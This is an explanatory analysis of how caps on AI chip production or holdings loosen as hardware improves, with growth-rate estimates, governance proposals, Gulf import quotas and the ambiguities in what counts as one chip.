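# How caps on AI chips loosen as hardware improves, and how they can be indexed to performance

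## What a cap on AI chips can count

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips that match or outperform it. A few companies design nearly all AI chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. Controlling hardware is therefore an attractive option for governments that want to slow AI development. Since 2025, several groups have published plans to control how many AI chips the world makes, who holds them, or what they may be used for.

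A cap on AI chips sets a maximum for production, imports or holdings. No global cap on production exists. Anyone who drafts one has to decide what it counts, and the choice matters more each year because hardware keeps improving. A cap of one million chips a year allows more computing power next year than this year if next year's chips are faster. The percentage by which a fixed cap loosens each year in this way is its erosion rate.

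### From wafer to operations per second

Chipmaking starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 300 millimetres across. The industry counts one wafer start each time a blank wafer enters production at a chip factory (a "fab"). Over the following months, the fab builds transistors and wiring on the wafer layer by layer, projecting light through patterned masks. It repeats the same design across the surface, and each copy is called a die. The H100's die covers 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, so only about 60 whole dies fit on a wafer. Manufacturers can save some defective dies by switching off the faulty parts, and they discard the others. The share of dies that are usable is called the yield.

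A packaging plant mounts the bare die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, on a base that carries the wiring between them. The memory supplies data fast enough to keep the die busy. Nvidia sells the finished package as a chip. An H100 contains one large compute die, while its successor, the B200, contains two, so there is no fixed ratio between wafers, dies and chips. Old and new designs also compete for the same factories, so a wafer used for an old design can't be used for a new one. The think tank IFP notes that the B200's generation, Blackwell, and the H100's older generation, Hopper, need much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity.

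Buyers want compute from the package, measured in operations per second. An H100 has 528 units for multiplying blocks of numbers, each unit performs 1,024 operations per clock tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock ticks about 1.83 billion times a second. Multiplying these three numbers gives a peak of roughly 989 trillion operations per second, though real workloads reach only part of that. The peak also depends on the length of the numbers, since the same chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. To account for this, US export rules multiply trillions of operations per second by bit length to get Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is about 15,800 for an H100. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" instead. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, uses that unit and argues that processing performance matters most directly for training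 but is also a strong proxy for the capacity to run finished models.

### Three units for one limit

A cap on AI chips can limit the number of packaged chips (a unit cap), the number of wafer starts that go to AI chips (a wafer cap), or total operations per second, measured in TPP or H100-equivalents (a performance cap).

A cap could count wafer starts, packaged chips or performance, and inspectors would have to check different things for each. Counting wafer starts would mean inspecting very few sites. According to treaty notes on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. But some of the same processes also make smartphone chips, so someone has to establish which wafers count toward the cap. The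 notes suggest recognising AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix-multiplication circuits. The memory is added only at packaging, so an inspector inside the fab would have to rely on the circuits. Packaged chips are easier to identify, and sales records list them. A cap on performance requires the same count of chips plus an agreed measurement of each chip model's performance.

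How chip shipments compare can depend on the unit used to count them. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025. Although there were fewer Blackwells, they had more total compute, because a B200 has more than twice the peak performance of an H100.

The arithmetic behind all three caps is short. Let Q be the quota, p the compute of each counted item, and C the admitted compute, meaning the total performance of the hardware that the cap allows in a given year. Then

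C = Q × p

If p grows by a fraction g each year and Q stays put, C grows by g as well. To hold C constant, next year's quota has to be Q/(1 + g), which is a cut of

1 − 1/(1 + g) = g/(1 + g)

The percentage cut in the quota is always smaller than the percentage growth in chip performance that it offsets. If performance doubles, which is 100% growth, a 50% cut is enough. But the cuts compound as performance keeps growing. The growth rates below are round numbers for illustration.

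| Yearly growth in p | Yearly cut in Q that holds C constant | C after five years if Q never changes | Q after five years if C is held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 3.1 times the start | 33% of the start |
| 50% | 33% | 7.6 times the start | 13% of the start |
| 100% | 50% | 32 times the start | 3% of the start |

Under a unit cap, p is the average performance of a chip. Under a wafer cap, p is the total performance of the good chips from one wafer, which can grow at a different rate. For example, putting two dies of the same design in a package instead of one doubles performance per chip but does not change performance per wafer. Under a performance cap, the counted item is a unit of performance, so p cannot grow and Q equals the admitted compute.

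Because p is an average over the chips producers choose to make, it can change even in a year without a new design, if sales shift towards the top of the range. C measures only hardware. Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same number of operations, and changing the hardware unit can't correct for that.

### Yearly output and installed stock

A cap can apply to the number of chips made each year or to the total stock of chips in existence. Under a constant cap on output, the stock can still grow for several years before it levels off. Suppose the cap allows one million H100-equivalents a year, the stock starts at zero, and every chip lasts five years. The stock reaches two million in the second year and five million in the fifth, then stays there because old chips retire as fast as new ones are added.

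That assumes p stays constant. If the cap counts chips, and each year's chips are 50 percent faster than the last, the number of chips in use still levels off at five years' worth, but their total compute then grows by 50 percent a year for as long as chips keep improving at that pace. The total is about 2.6 times the compute of the latest year's chips, because the newest chips contribute the most.

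A cap on the stock avoids the build-up. But if it counts chips, an owner at the limit can still add computing power by replacing an old chip with a faster one. A stock cap is also harder to enforce, because inspectors must find chips that have already left the factory.

The closest thing to a precedent, the US "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, fell between the two types. It limited advanced chip imports by most countries outside a circle of close allies. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), each of these countries could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. The limit applied to the three-year total, so it set no separate limit for any single year and did not cover chips already in the country. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

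### Who has proposed limits, and in what unit

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proposing a plain production cap. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls that could stop training runs above a chosen size. These controls include production quotas, export controls, chip registries and limits built into the hardware. The rules would define "how many chips can be produced and/or sold", which, read literally, is a cap on units. The paper does not discuss whether a quota in wafers or performance would work better.

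They pay more attention to keeping their training compute threshold, the point at which their pause would begin, up to date. They expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold obsolete, because developers will need fewer operations to reach the same capability. They propose that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold, using capability tests as a guide. When a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the panel can change the threshold. A chip that is twice as fast would not trigger a revision, and the threshold would not need one, because it limits total operations regardless of the chip used. A production quota counted in chips, however, allows more computation as chips get faster.

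*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would also track new chips as they leave production and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The parties could change the training thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

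None of this limits how many chips the world makes. According to the notes on the book's website, the treaty design "invites chip production to continue" because the chips have valuable uses, and the alternative is a ban on all new AI chips if monitoring or preventing smuggling proves infeasible. A total ban would not need adjusting as hardware improves, because it would allow no new chips, whatever their performance.

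The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is the only hardware number in the draft that hardware progress could have eroded, but it holds because it is defined by performance. It allows 16 H100s, or eight chips that are twice as fast. The price of reaching the limit still falls as hardware improves. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. If the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 percent a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives, the same amount of compute would cost under $100,000 five years later.

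AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of events called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and send all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. They also set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together.

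Compute keeps growing fast under Plan A. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, quotes the plan's compute supplement as projecting that the stock will grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of five) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 1.3 to 2) a year after that. These figures are for total compute, so they already include faster chips. The plan includes a quota on quantities only as a contingency for consumer electronics. If production of phones and computers were heading for about twice its present level, enough for somebody to assemble a secret training cluster from them, governments might introduce tradable production permits, have manufacturers redesign the processors so that they cannot train AI, or do both and exempt the redesigned ones.

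Forethought objects that this leaves far too much hardware in place. It reads the plan as letting compute rise about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, a runaway cycle of AI systems improving AI systems would go much faster than it would have without the plan. Forethought leans towards banning the construction of new compute and new fabs at the start and letting capabilities rise slowly through software, partly because governments can add compute later if they need it but will be very reluctant to destroy data centres and fabs they have already built. Unlike a ban on new compute, a ban on new fabs alone would leave the old ones running. It would work like a wafer cap at today's capacity, allowing more compute whenever designers got more out of a wafer.

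The proposals include ways to revise their numbers: the Pause Button paper's expert panel, MIRI's modifiable thresholds, and Plan A's rising ceiling. These adjust what developers may train, but none of them lowers a production quota as p rises.

### Whether a limit on output acts too slowly

An output cap does not restrict chips that already exist. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. A limit on next year's production would therefore do little to slow AI development within months.

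Most of this hardware is very new. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Luke Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, roughly 70 percent of the stock at the end of any year was added during that year, so about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in place at the end of 2025 would date from that year. Because the stock grows this quickly, a limit on additions soon makes a difference. The compute of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Suppose governments had frozen output at its 2025 level from January 2026. Ignoring retirements, the stock would reach 34 million H100-equivalents after one year and 48 million after two. If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach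 55 million after one year and about 142 million after two.

This comparison somewhat overstates the cap's effect because it assumes that sales would otherwise have kept multiplying by 2.5. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) finds that chip manufacturing has become the tightest limit on new compute and that new capacity takes years to build. If limited manufacturing would keep sales from multiplying by 2.5 anyway, the cap removes less.

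A limit on chip production can quickly slow the growth of the stock, but it shrinks the stock only as chips wear out. Because the stock is young, that takes years. If production had stopped at the end of 2025 and every chip lasted five years, about 70 percent of the compute would still be running at the end of 2029.

A rule has to cover chips already in use if it is to have an effect within months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute and have an independent auditor check it. The companies would then move much of that compute from research on stronger models (capabilities research) to other work, such as serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping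 this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the runaway cycle by a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to put a more durable regime in place. A percentage cap can take effect without waiting for any chips to retire, but it also erodes as companies add hardware, because a company that triples its hardware can triple its capabilities research and still comply.

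## How much compute a fixed number of chips admits each year

A cap on the number of chips loosens as fast as the average chip improves. The available data support rates from 36 percent to about 75 percent a year, depending on which chips an analyst includes, how heavily the analyst weights the best-selling ones, and the numerical precision at which performance is measured. The compute allowed under a fixed cap doubles in about 27 months at the low rate and about 15 months at the high rate.

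### The trend across all designs

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the 16-bit performance of AI chips has grown by 36 percent a year. Its database holds over 180 chips, including any used to train a notable model. These range from flagship data-centre chips to gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4070 and small cards such as the L4. The estimate weights every design equally, so one that sold a few thousand copies counts as much as the H100. The trend therefore describes the designs on offer, but the compute admitted under a unit cap depends on which chips people buy.

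The 36 percent figure also leaves out much of the gain from matrix-multiplication units, which perform most AI computation. For many chips, Epoch's 16-bit series counts only the general-purpose circuits. It lists the A100, Nvidia's flagship of 2020, at 78 trillion operations per second, although the chip's matrix units reach 312 trillion. With matrix units counted, Nvidia's best chip went from about 125 trillion operations per second in 2017 (the V100) to 2,500 trillion in 2025 (the B300), which is growth of 44 percent a year. Starting one model earlier would give a much higher rate, because the P100 of 2016 had no matrix units and reached only about 21 trillion. The V100 was six times as fast little more than a year later. A forecast should not include that jump, because introducing matrix units was a one-time change.

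### The chips in the largest supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) measured chips that large buyers had installed. It collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Performance per chip in these machines grew 1.6-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 1.7. For 16-bit chips in general, the paper cites growth of 1.38-fold a year, with an interval of 1.28 to 1.48. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Pilz and colleagues think it arises because the largest supercomputers mostly use leading chips.

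That makes 60 percent a better guide than 36 percent for a cap on data-centre chips, since the companies that build the largest machines also buy a large share of the supply. But the sample covers only the top of the market, and public sources are incomplete. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Google's chips are especially underrepresented because Google rarely publicises where it installs them.

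The number of chips in a leading machine also grew 1.6-fold a year. Combined with the growth in performance per chip, this raised total performance about 2.5-fold a year. A cap that fixed the number of chips per machine would still have allowed about half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale).

### From one generation to the next

Both trends are averages over many years. A producer under a unit cap would choose from a few models, each much faster than the one before. The table lists Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2020. Shipping dates for the first four are from Epoch AI, and performance figures are from Nvidia's specifications, which are preliminary for Rubin. All performance figures are "dense", meaning they exclude the speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. The Blackwell figures are for the versions in Nvidia's rack systems, which are the most common and are rated about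 10 percent higher than the standalone chips.

| Chip | First shipments | 16-bit, trillion operations per second | 8-bit, trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | 312 | 624 | 4,992 |
| H100 | By October 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | about 15,800 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | Mid-2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 140,000 |

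Epoch AI notes that Nvidia recently began shipping Rubin and had not recognised any revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

For the A100, H100 and B200, the choice of measure makes no difference, because each is twice as fast in 8-bit work as in 16-bit work. The choice does matter for the B300, which matches the B200's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds but performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, compared with the B200's 10,000 trillion. TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length, so the B300's is 50% higher. The measures differ more for Rubin, whose 16-bit speed is 1.6 times the B300's and whose 8-bit speed is 3.5 times the B300's.

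The next table converts these steps into yearly rates, using assumed launch dates of June 2020, October 2022, November 2024, June 2025 and September 2026.

| Step | Years | Growth in 16-bit performance | Per year | Growth in TPP | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 2.3 | 3.2-fold | 64% | 3.2-fold | 64% |
| H100 to B200 | 2.1 | 2.5-fold | 56% | 2.5-fold | 56% |
| B200 to B300 | 0.6 | none | 0% | 1.5-fold | 100% |
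| B300 to Rubin | 1.3 | 1.6-fold | 46% | 2.3-fold | 97% |
| A100 to Rubin | 6.3 | 12.8-fold | 50% | 28-fold | 70% |

The yearly rates for the two latest steps deserve little weight, because moving a launch date by three months changes them a lot. The bottom row is more reliable because it covers six years, over which performance across the same five chips grew by 50 percent a year in 16-bit work and 70 percent a year in TPP. For running finished models, Nvidia also advertises a higher 4-bit figure for Rubin of 50,000 trillion operations per second, which relies on a technique that compresses data inside the chip. A rule that counted this figure would put Rubin's TPP at 200,000 and the growth rate in TPP at 80 percent a year.

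Whether 50 or 70 percent is more accurate depends on which number format developers use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by dense 8-bit operations, on the understanding that 8-bit formats are now widely used for running models and for training at the major labs. It adds that the choice of format makes little difference in most cases. That was true up to the B200, but Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision and almost nine times as fast at 8-bit. The 16-bit rate therefore understates how quickly a cap loosens for developers who already use 8-bit formats.

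All of these measures count arithmetic, but a chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips. Epoch publishes an index of inference performance (how well chips run finished models) that takes memory and communication into account. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The capacity behind each unit of 8-bit compute therefore rose by about 77 percent. If a regulator is concerned with how many AI agents a country can run, even the TPP rate may be too low.

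### The average chip sold

A new chip model changes how much compute a fixed number of chips admits only as it replaces older models in production. The following table shows average compute per chip, calculated by adding up the quarterly estimates of Nvidia's sales in Epoch AI's January 2026 data and dividing total compute by the number of chips. H100-equivalents here use the 8-bit definition.

| Period | Chips sold, millions | H100-equivalents, millions | Average per chip | Change in average |
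|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from February) | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.35 | |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 1.10 | 0.85 | +143% |
| 2024 | 3.84 | 3.32 | 0.87 | +2% |
| 2025 (to late October) | 3.58 | 6.69 | 1.87 | +116% |

The average rose 5.3-fold in three years, or about 75 percent a year. That rate is probably too high for a forecast, because the three years of sales data contain two generational jumps that took more than four years from launch to launch. In 2022 most buyers were still getting the A100, by then a two-year-old design, and in 2025 most were getting Blackwell. Between the launches of the A100 and the B200, 8-bit performance improved by about 60 percent a year.

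The yearly changes are uneven. The average chip improved by 2 percent during 2024, but by the start of 2026 the same number of chips would have provided more than twice the compute. An official who set a unit cap at the start of 2024 and checked it a year later might have concluded that erosion was a minor problem.

New generations of chips quickly replace old ones in sales. Blackwell chips made up about 17 percent of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter of 2024 and 86 percent in the third quarter of 2025. By the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the B300 alone made up most of the compute Nvidia was selling. If Rubin spreads at the same pace, the average chip sold will have most of Rubin's advantage over the B300 within about a year of Rubin's launch.

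A unit cap would have limited the growth of compute much more in 2024 than in 2025. In 2024 Nvidia sold three times as many chips as in 2023, and the average chip hardly changed, so almost all of the growth in compute came from volume. In the first three quarters of 2025, Nvidia sold 3.28 million chips, up 25 percent from 2.63 million in the same months of 2024, yet compute grew 2.9-fold. If a cap had held Nvidia to the 2024 number without changing the 2025 mix of models, compute would still have grown 2.3-fold, only a fifth below the actual total for those months.

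Google's TPU chips are a more recent example. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by Josh You, estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent from the previous quarter, while their combined compute doubled because newer models made up more of the total. Epoch's earlier data give about 780,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, with a combined compute of 0.8 million H100-equivalents. A year later, almost the same number of chips provided 2 million H100-equivalents, so a cap at the 2025 number of chips would have permitted nearly all of the increase. Epoch made the two estimates ten months apart, and either could be off by a fifth or more, so the close match in chip numbers is partly luck. The rise in compute per chip, from about 1.0 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, is easier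 to trust because it depends mainly on which models Broadcom shipped.

Epoch's 90 percent intervals for individual Nvidia chips and quarters mostly span a factor of two, but an error in the total number of chips cancels out when compute is divided by units. An error in the mix of chips does affect the average compute per chip. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, while Nvidia disclosed 4 million and 3 million. Using Nvidia's numbers would raise the average over the whole period by only about 6 percent.

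Trade policy can also change the average compute per chip. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with US export rules, giving it about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit performance. The H20 made up a quarter of Nvidia's unit sales in 2024 but only 4 percent of the compute. Without it, the average chip that year would have provided 1.11 H100-equivalents instead of 0.87, and the average would have grown 30 percent over 2023 instead of 2 percent. When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it raised the average without any improvement in technology.

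Adding the other large suppliers (Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) lowers the average, since many of their chips are less powerful. In Epoch's data, the average chip from the five suppliers was worth 0.63 H100-equivalents in 2024 and about twice that in the first three quarters of 2025. Part of this increase came from Amazon dropping its oldest models. It had sold an estimated million of them in 2024, each worth about a fifth of an H100. If a worldwide cap had counted those chips, they would have used up a large part of the quota while adding very little compute. When suppliers later withdraw such chips, much faster ones can take their place under the cap.

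### A cap of one million chips a year

Suppose governments cap world production at one million AI chips a year and never revise the number. The table shows how much compute the cap allows, relative to its first year, at several of the growth rates above.

| Yearly growth per chip | Where the rate comes from | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | All AI chip designs, 16-bit | 4.7 times | 22 times |
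| 50% | A100 to Rubin, 16-bit | 7.6 times | 58 times |
| 60% | Chips in leading supercomputers | 10 times | 110 times |
| 70% | A100 to Rubin, TPP | 14 times | 202 times |
| 80% | A100 to Rubin, TPP with Nvidia's higher 4-bit figure | 19 times | 357 times |

A difference of 44 percentage points in yearly growth compounds to a fourfold difference in compute after five years and a sixteenfold difference after ten. If the first year's million chips were all B300s, they would provide about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Ten years later, the cap would admit 55 million H100-equivalents a year at the lowest growth rate and 900 million at the highest. By comparison, about 20 million had been sold in total by the end of 2025.

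Improving hardware also limits how long a deep cut lasts. If a cap halves the number of chips made each year, the compute they add returns to its old level after 2.3 years if performance per chip grows 36 percent a year, and after 14 months if it grows 80 percent. If the cap cuts the number by 90 percent, the return takes about seven and a half years at the lower rate and just under four at the higher one.

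Few engineers would expect a chip to improve by 80 percent a year for a decade, partly because of the electricity it would need. Pilz and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance per watt of leading supercomputers grew 1.34-fold each year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that pace of efficiency gains, performance growth of 36 percent a year would leave a chip's power draw nearly unchanged. Growth of 80 percent a year would raise it about 19-fold in ten years, so a package like the B300, which draws 1,400 watts today, would draw almost 27 kilowatts. Power per chip has been rising (the A100 drew 400 watts), but not that fast. Shorter numbers need less energy per operation, so they can ease the problem for a while, but the industry has already gone from 16 bits to 4, and only two more halvings remain before numbers reach a single bit.

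For a ten-year cap, 36 to 60 percent a year therefore seems the better planning range. For the next two years, the higher rates are safer. A cap that started now would begin with B300s and soon fill up with Rubin chips. Replacing all the B300s would multiply the cap's 16-bit compute by 1.6, its TPP by 2.3 and its 8-bit compute by 3.5. Epoch AI suggests that the latest sales figures may reflect a lull between generations, which would make late 2026 an especially misleading time to measure growth. A smooth rate of 50 percent would predict 2.25-fold growth over two years. Actual growth could be flat for several months and then faster than that rate, so a quota based on it would be too tight in some years and too loose in others.

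### Quotas for the Gulf states

Governments have already negotiated over numbers of chips. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027, and perhaps until 2030. One-fifth would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. The figure came from people familiar with a draft, so it shows what the negotiators were considering but isn't evidence of a binding quota.

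A quota in those words would be a pure unit cap, and it would tend to loosen because "most advanced" refers to a different chip every year or two. Half a million B300s are about 1.3 million H100-equivalents by Epoch's 8-bit definition, while half a million Rubin chips are 4.4 million. In 16-bit terms the increase is smaller, from 1.3 million to 2 million. If the arrangement ran to 2030 and chips improved by 36 percent a year from the B300 onwards, the last year's imports would provide as much compute as 2.3 million B300s. At 80 percent a year, they would provide as much as more than 9 million.

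In November 2025, the US Commerce Department announced approvals for G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Each approval was for a total amount rather than a yearly allowance. Because the limit is set in equivalents of a named chip, it avoids most of the loosening that hardware improvements cause, as does the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

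The number of faster chips the quota allows depends on the measure used to compare them. Thirty-five thousand B300s match about 21,900 Rubin chips in 16-bit performance, 15,000 in TPP and 10,000 in 8-bit performance. A buyer who could choose the 16-bit conversion would receive more than twice the 8-bit compute of the original quota. The name of the reference chip can also be ambiguous. Nvidia uses "GB300" for systems that combine each ordinary processor with two B300s, so 35,000 GB300s could mean 35,000 B300s or 70,000.

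## What counts as one chip, and how producers respond to a unit cap

A unit cap needs a definition of a unit, and the industry has no stable one. Nvidia has changed its definition twice since March 2025. The definition affects how fast a cap loosens, because a producer limited to a fixed number of units has a reason to put more computing power into each.

### Dies, packages and racks

The B200, B300 and Rubin have two compute dies in each package, while the H100 had one. Nvidia at first counted each Blackwell package as one GPU, its usual word for an AI chip, and named a rack of 72 packages "NVL72". In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said this had been a mistake. According to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he said that each die would count as a GPU from then on, and that the way Nvidia assembled them "could change from time to time". Nvidia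 then called the planned Rubin rack "NVL144". SemiAnalysis' *Jensen math changes every year* notes that it would still hold 72 packages, like the rack before it.

Nvidia did not keep the new count for long. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia shows off its latest data center GPU, the Blackwell Ultra* reported that Nvidia had announced a server board with eight B300 packages as the "NVL16", but TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300* describes the B300 board as a standard 8-GPU configuration. By March 2026 the Rubin rack was called NVL72 again. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026) suggests that naming racks after dies had been too large a break with the old names. In the speech in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Huang used "NVLink 144" for a different, larger rack that holds 144 packages. The number 144 therefore referred to 72 packages in 2025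 and to 144 packages a year later.

Counting dies can make growth look faster than it is. In October 2025, according to *NVIDIA at GTC October*, a transcript published by Investing.com, Huang compared 4 million Hopper GPUs with the 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs that Nvidia expected to ship through 2026. The 20 million are dies, two to a package, so the increase in packages is from 4 million to 10 million, or 2.5-fold instead of fivefold. The size of a quota set in "GPUs" would likewise depend on whether Nvidia uses the word for a die or a package. Half a million Rubin GPUs a year, the number in the reported agreement with the United Arab Emirates, would be 500,000 packages under today's naming and 250,000 under the naming of 2025.

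The extreme case is the WSE-3, a processor from the California company Cerebras that takes up almost a whole wafer. It covers about 46,000 square millimetres, as much as 57 H100 dies. Each WSE-3 is one die, one chip and one wafer, so for this product a unit cap is also a wafer cap. Nvidia reaches a similar scale by wiring many packages together. In the October speech, Huang showed a large disc to illustrate how big a single chip would have to be to match a rack of 72 packages, and he described the rack as "one GPU".

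### What a cap of 100,000 units admits

The table shows how much compute a cap of 100,000 units allows under five definitions of a unit, in millions of H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. The figures are based on the ratings of the two newest chips in Nvidia's rack systems.

| One unit is | Compute dies per unit | If all are B300s | If all are Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compute die | 1 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
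| A package | 2 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| A board with two packages | 4 | 0.51 | 1.8 |
| A server tray with four packages | 8 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| A rack with 72 packages | 144 | 18 | 64 |

With H100s, the first two definitions would both give 0.1 million. Under the loosest definition, 100,000 racks of B300s would provide almost as much compute as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Nobody is likely to propose a cap explicitly on racks, but a rule on "AI processors" or "accelerator systems" would let a seller argue about which definition applies.

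A cap also erodes faster if it counts packages rather than dies. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit performance grew 8.8-fold per package and 4.4-fold per die. With the launch dates assumed earlier, that is growth of about 74 percent a year per package and 46 percent per die. Most of the gain from the H100 to the B200 came from adding a second die to the package. The B200 package is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 package, but each of its dies is only about 26 percent faster than the H100's.

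Counting dies is also flawed because dies differ in size. AMD's MI300X is about 1.3 times as fast as an H100 and divides its computing circuits among eight small dies, so it would count as eight units under a cap on compute dies, while the wafer-scale WSE-3 would count as one. AMD would respond by making fewer, larger dies. Lithography machines limit how large an ordinary die can be, which would limit this response, but the rule would still need a special provision for wafer-scale processors. It would also have to exclude memory dies, since each package contains dozens.

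### Why sellers would fill the quota with their strongest chips

The growth rates in the previous section come from a market without a cap and may understate growth under one. If a cap keeps sales below demand, the right to sell one more chip becomes valuable, and a weak chip uses up that right just as a strong one does. Data-centre buyers want compute and will pay more for a strong chip, so sellers fill the quota with the most powerful chips they can make.

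The reasoning is standard in trade economics. In Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, two versions of it appear. In the first, by Falvey, each model has a fixed quality. A quota adds the same amount of money to the price of every model, which is a smaller percentage of an expensive one, so the better model becomes relatively cheaper and its share of sales grows. In the second, by Rodriguez, the producer chooses the quality. Total services S equal the quality x of each item times the number of items Q:

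S = x × Q

Rodriguez's equation has the same form as the one for admitted compute, C = Q × p, with x in place of p. Rodriguez shows that a binding limit on Q leads competitive producers to raise x, while a tax set as a percentage of the price does not change x.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a small chip costs $10,000 and provides one H100-equivalent, while a large one costs $40,000 and provides 3.5. Without a cap, the small chip is cheaper per H100-equivalent, at $10,000 against about $11,400. If a cap makes the right to sell one chip worth $30,000, the prices rise to $40,000 and $70,000. The large chip then costs $20,000 per H100-equivalent, half as much as the small one.

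These responses depend on the cap being tight enough. If factories cannot make as many chips as the quota allows, the right to sell one is worth nothing and producers have no new reason to change their designs. They would keep trying to earn the most from scarce wafers and memory.

If the cap binds, the quickest response is to stop making weak chips. If the five large suppliers had made only H100s in 2024, the same number of chips would have provided about 60 percent more compute. In the first three quarters of 2025, a complete switch to B300s would have doubled total compute. Neither gain requires a new design. The speed of the switch would depend on whether companies could trade their quotas. Without trading, Amazon would have to develop a stronger chip to get more compute from its share, whereas with trading it could sell its rights to Nvidia at once.

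A unit cap would also shift producers' design goals from output per watt towards output per chip. Designers now focus on output per watt because data centres are short of electricity. Huang called power "the ultimate limiter" in March 2025 and compared Blackwell with Hopper at equal power rather than at an equal number of chips. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports that Nvidia promotes Rubin the same way, claiming roughly ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) per megawatt as its current Blackwell rack. A chip that was 30 percent faster but drew twice the power would sell poorly today, but some buyers would want it under a tight unit cap, because fewer chips would share the same electricity supply.

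So past rates probably understate growth under a cap, though there are two reasons they might not. Nvidia already competes to offer the fastest chip, so it has less room than its rivals to shift its sales toward faster chips. A deep cut in sales would also leave fewer chips to cover the cost of each new design. Higher prices could make up for that if producers kept the extra revenue, but less so if the government auctioned the permits and kept the money.

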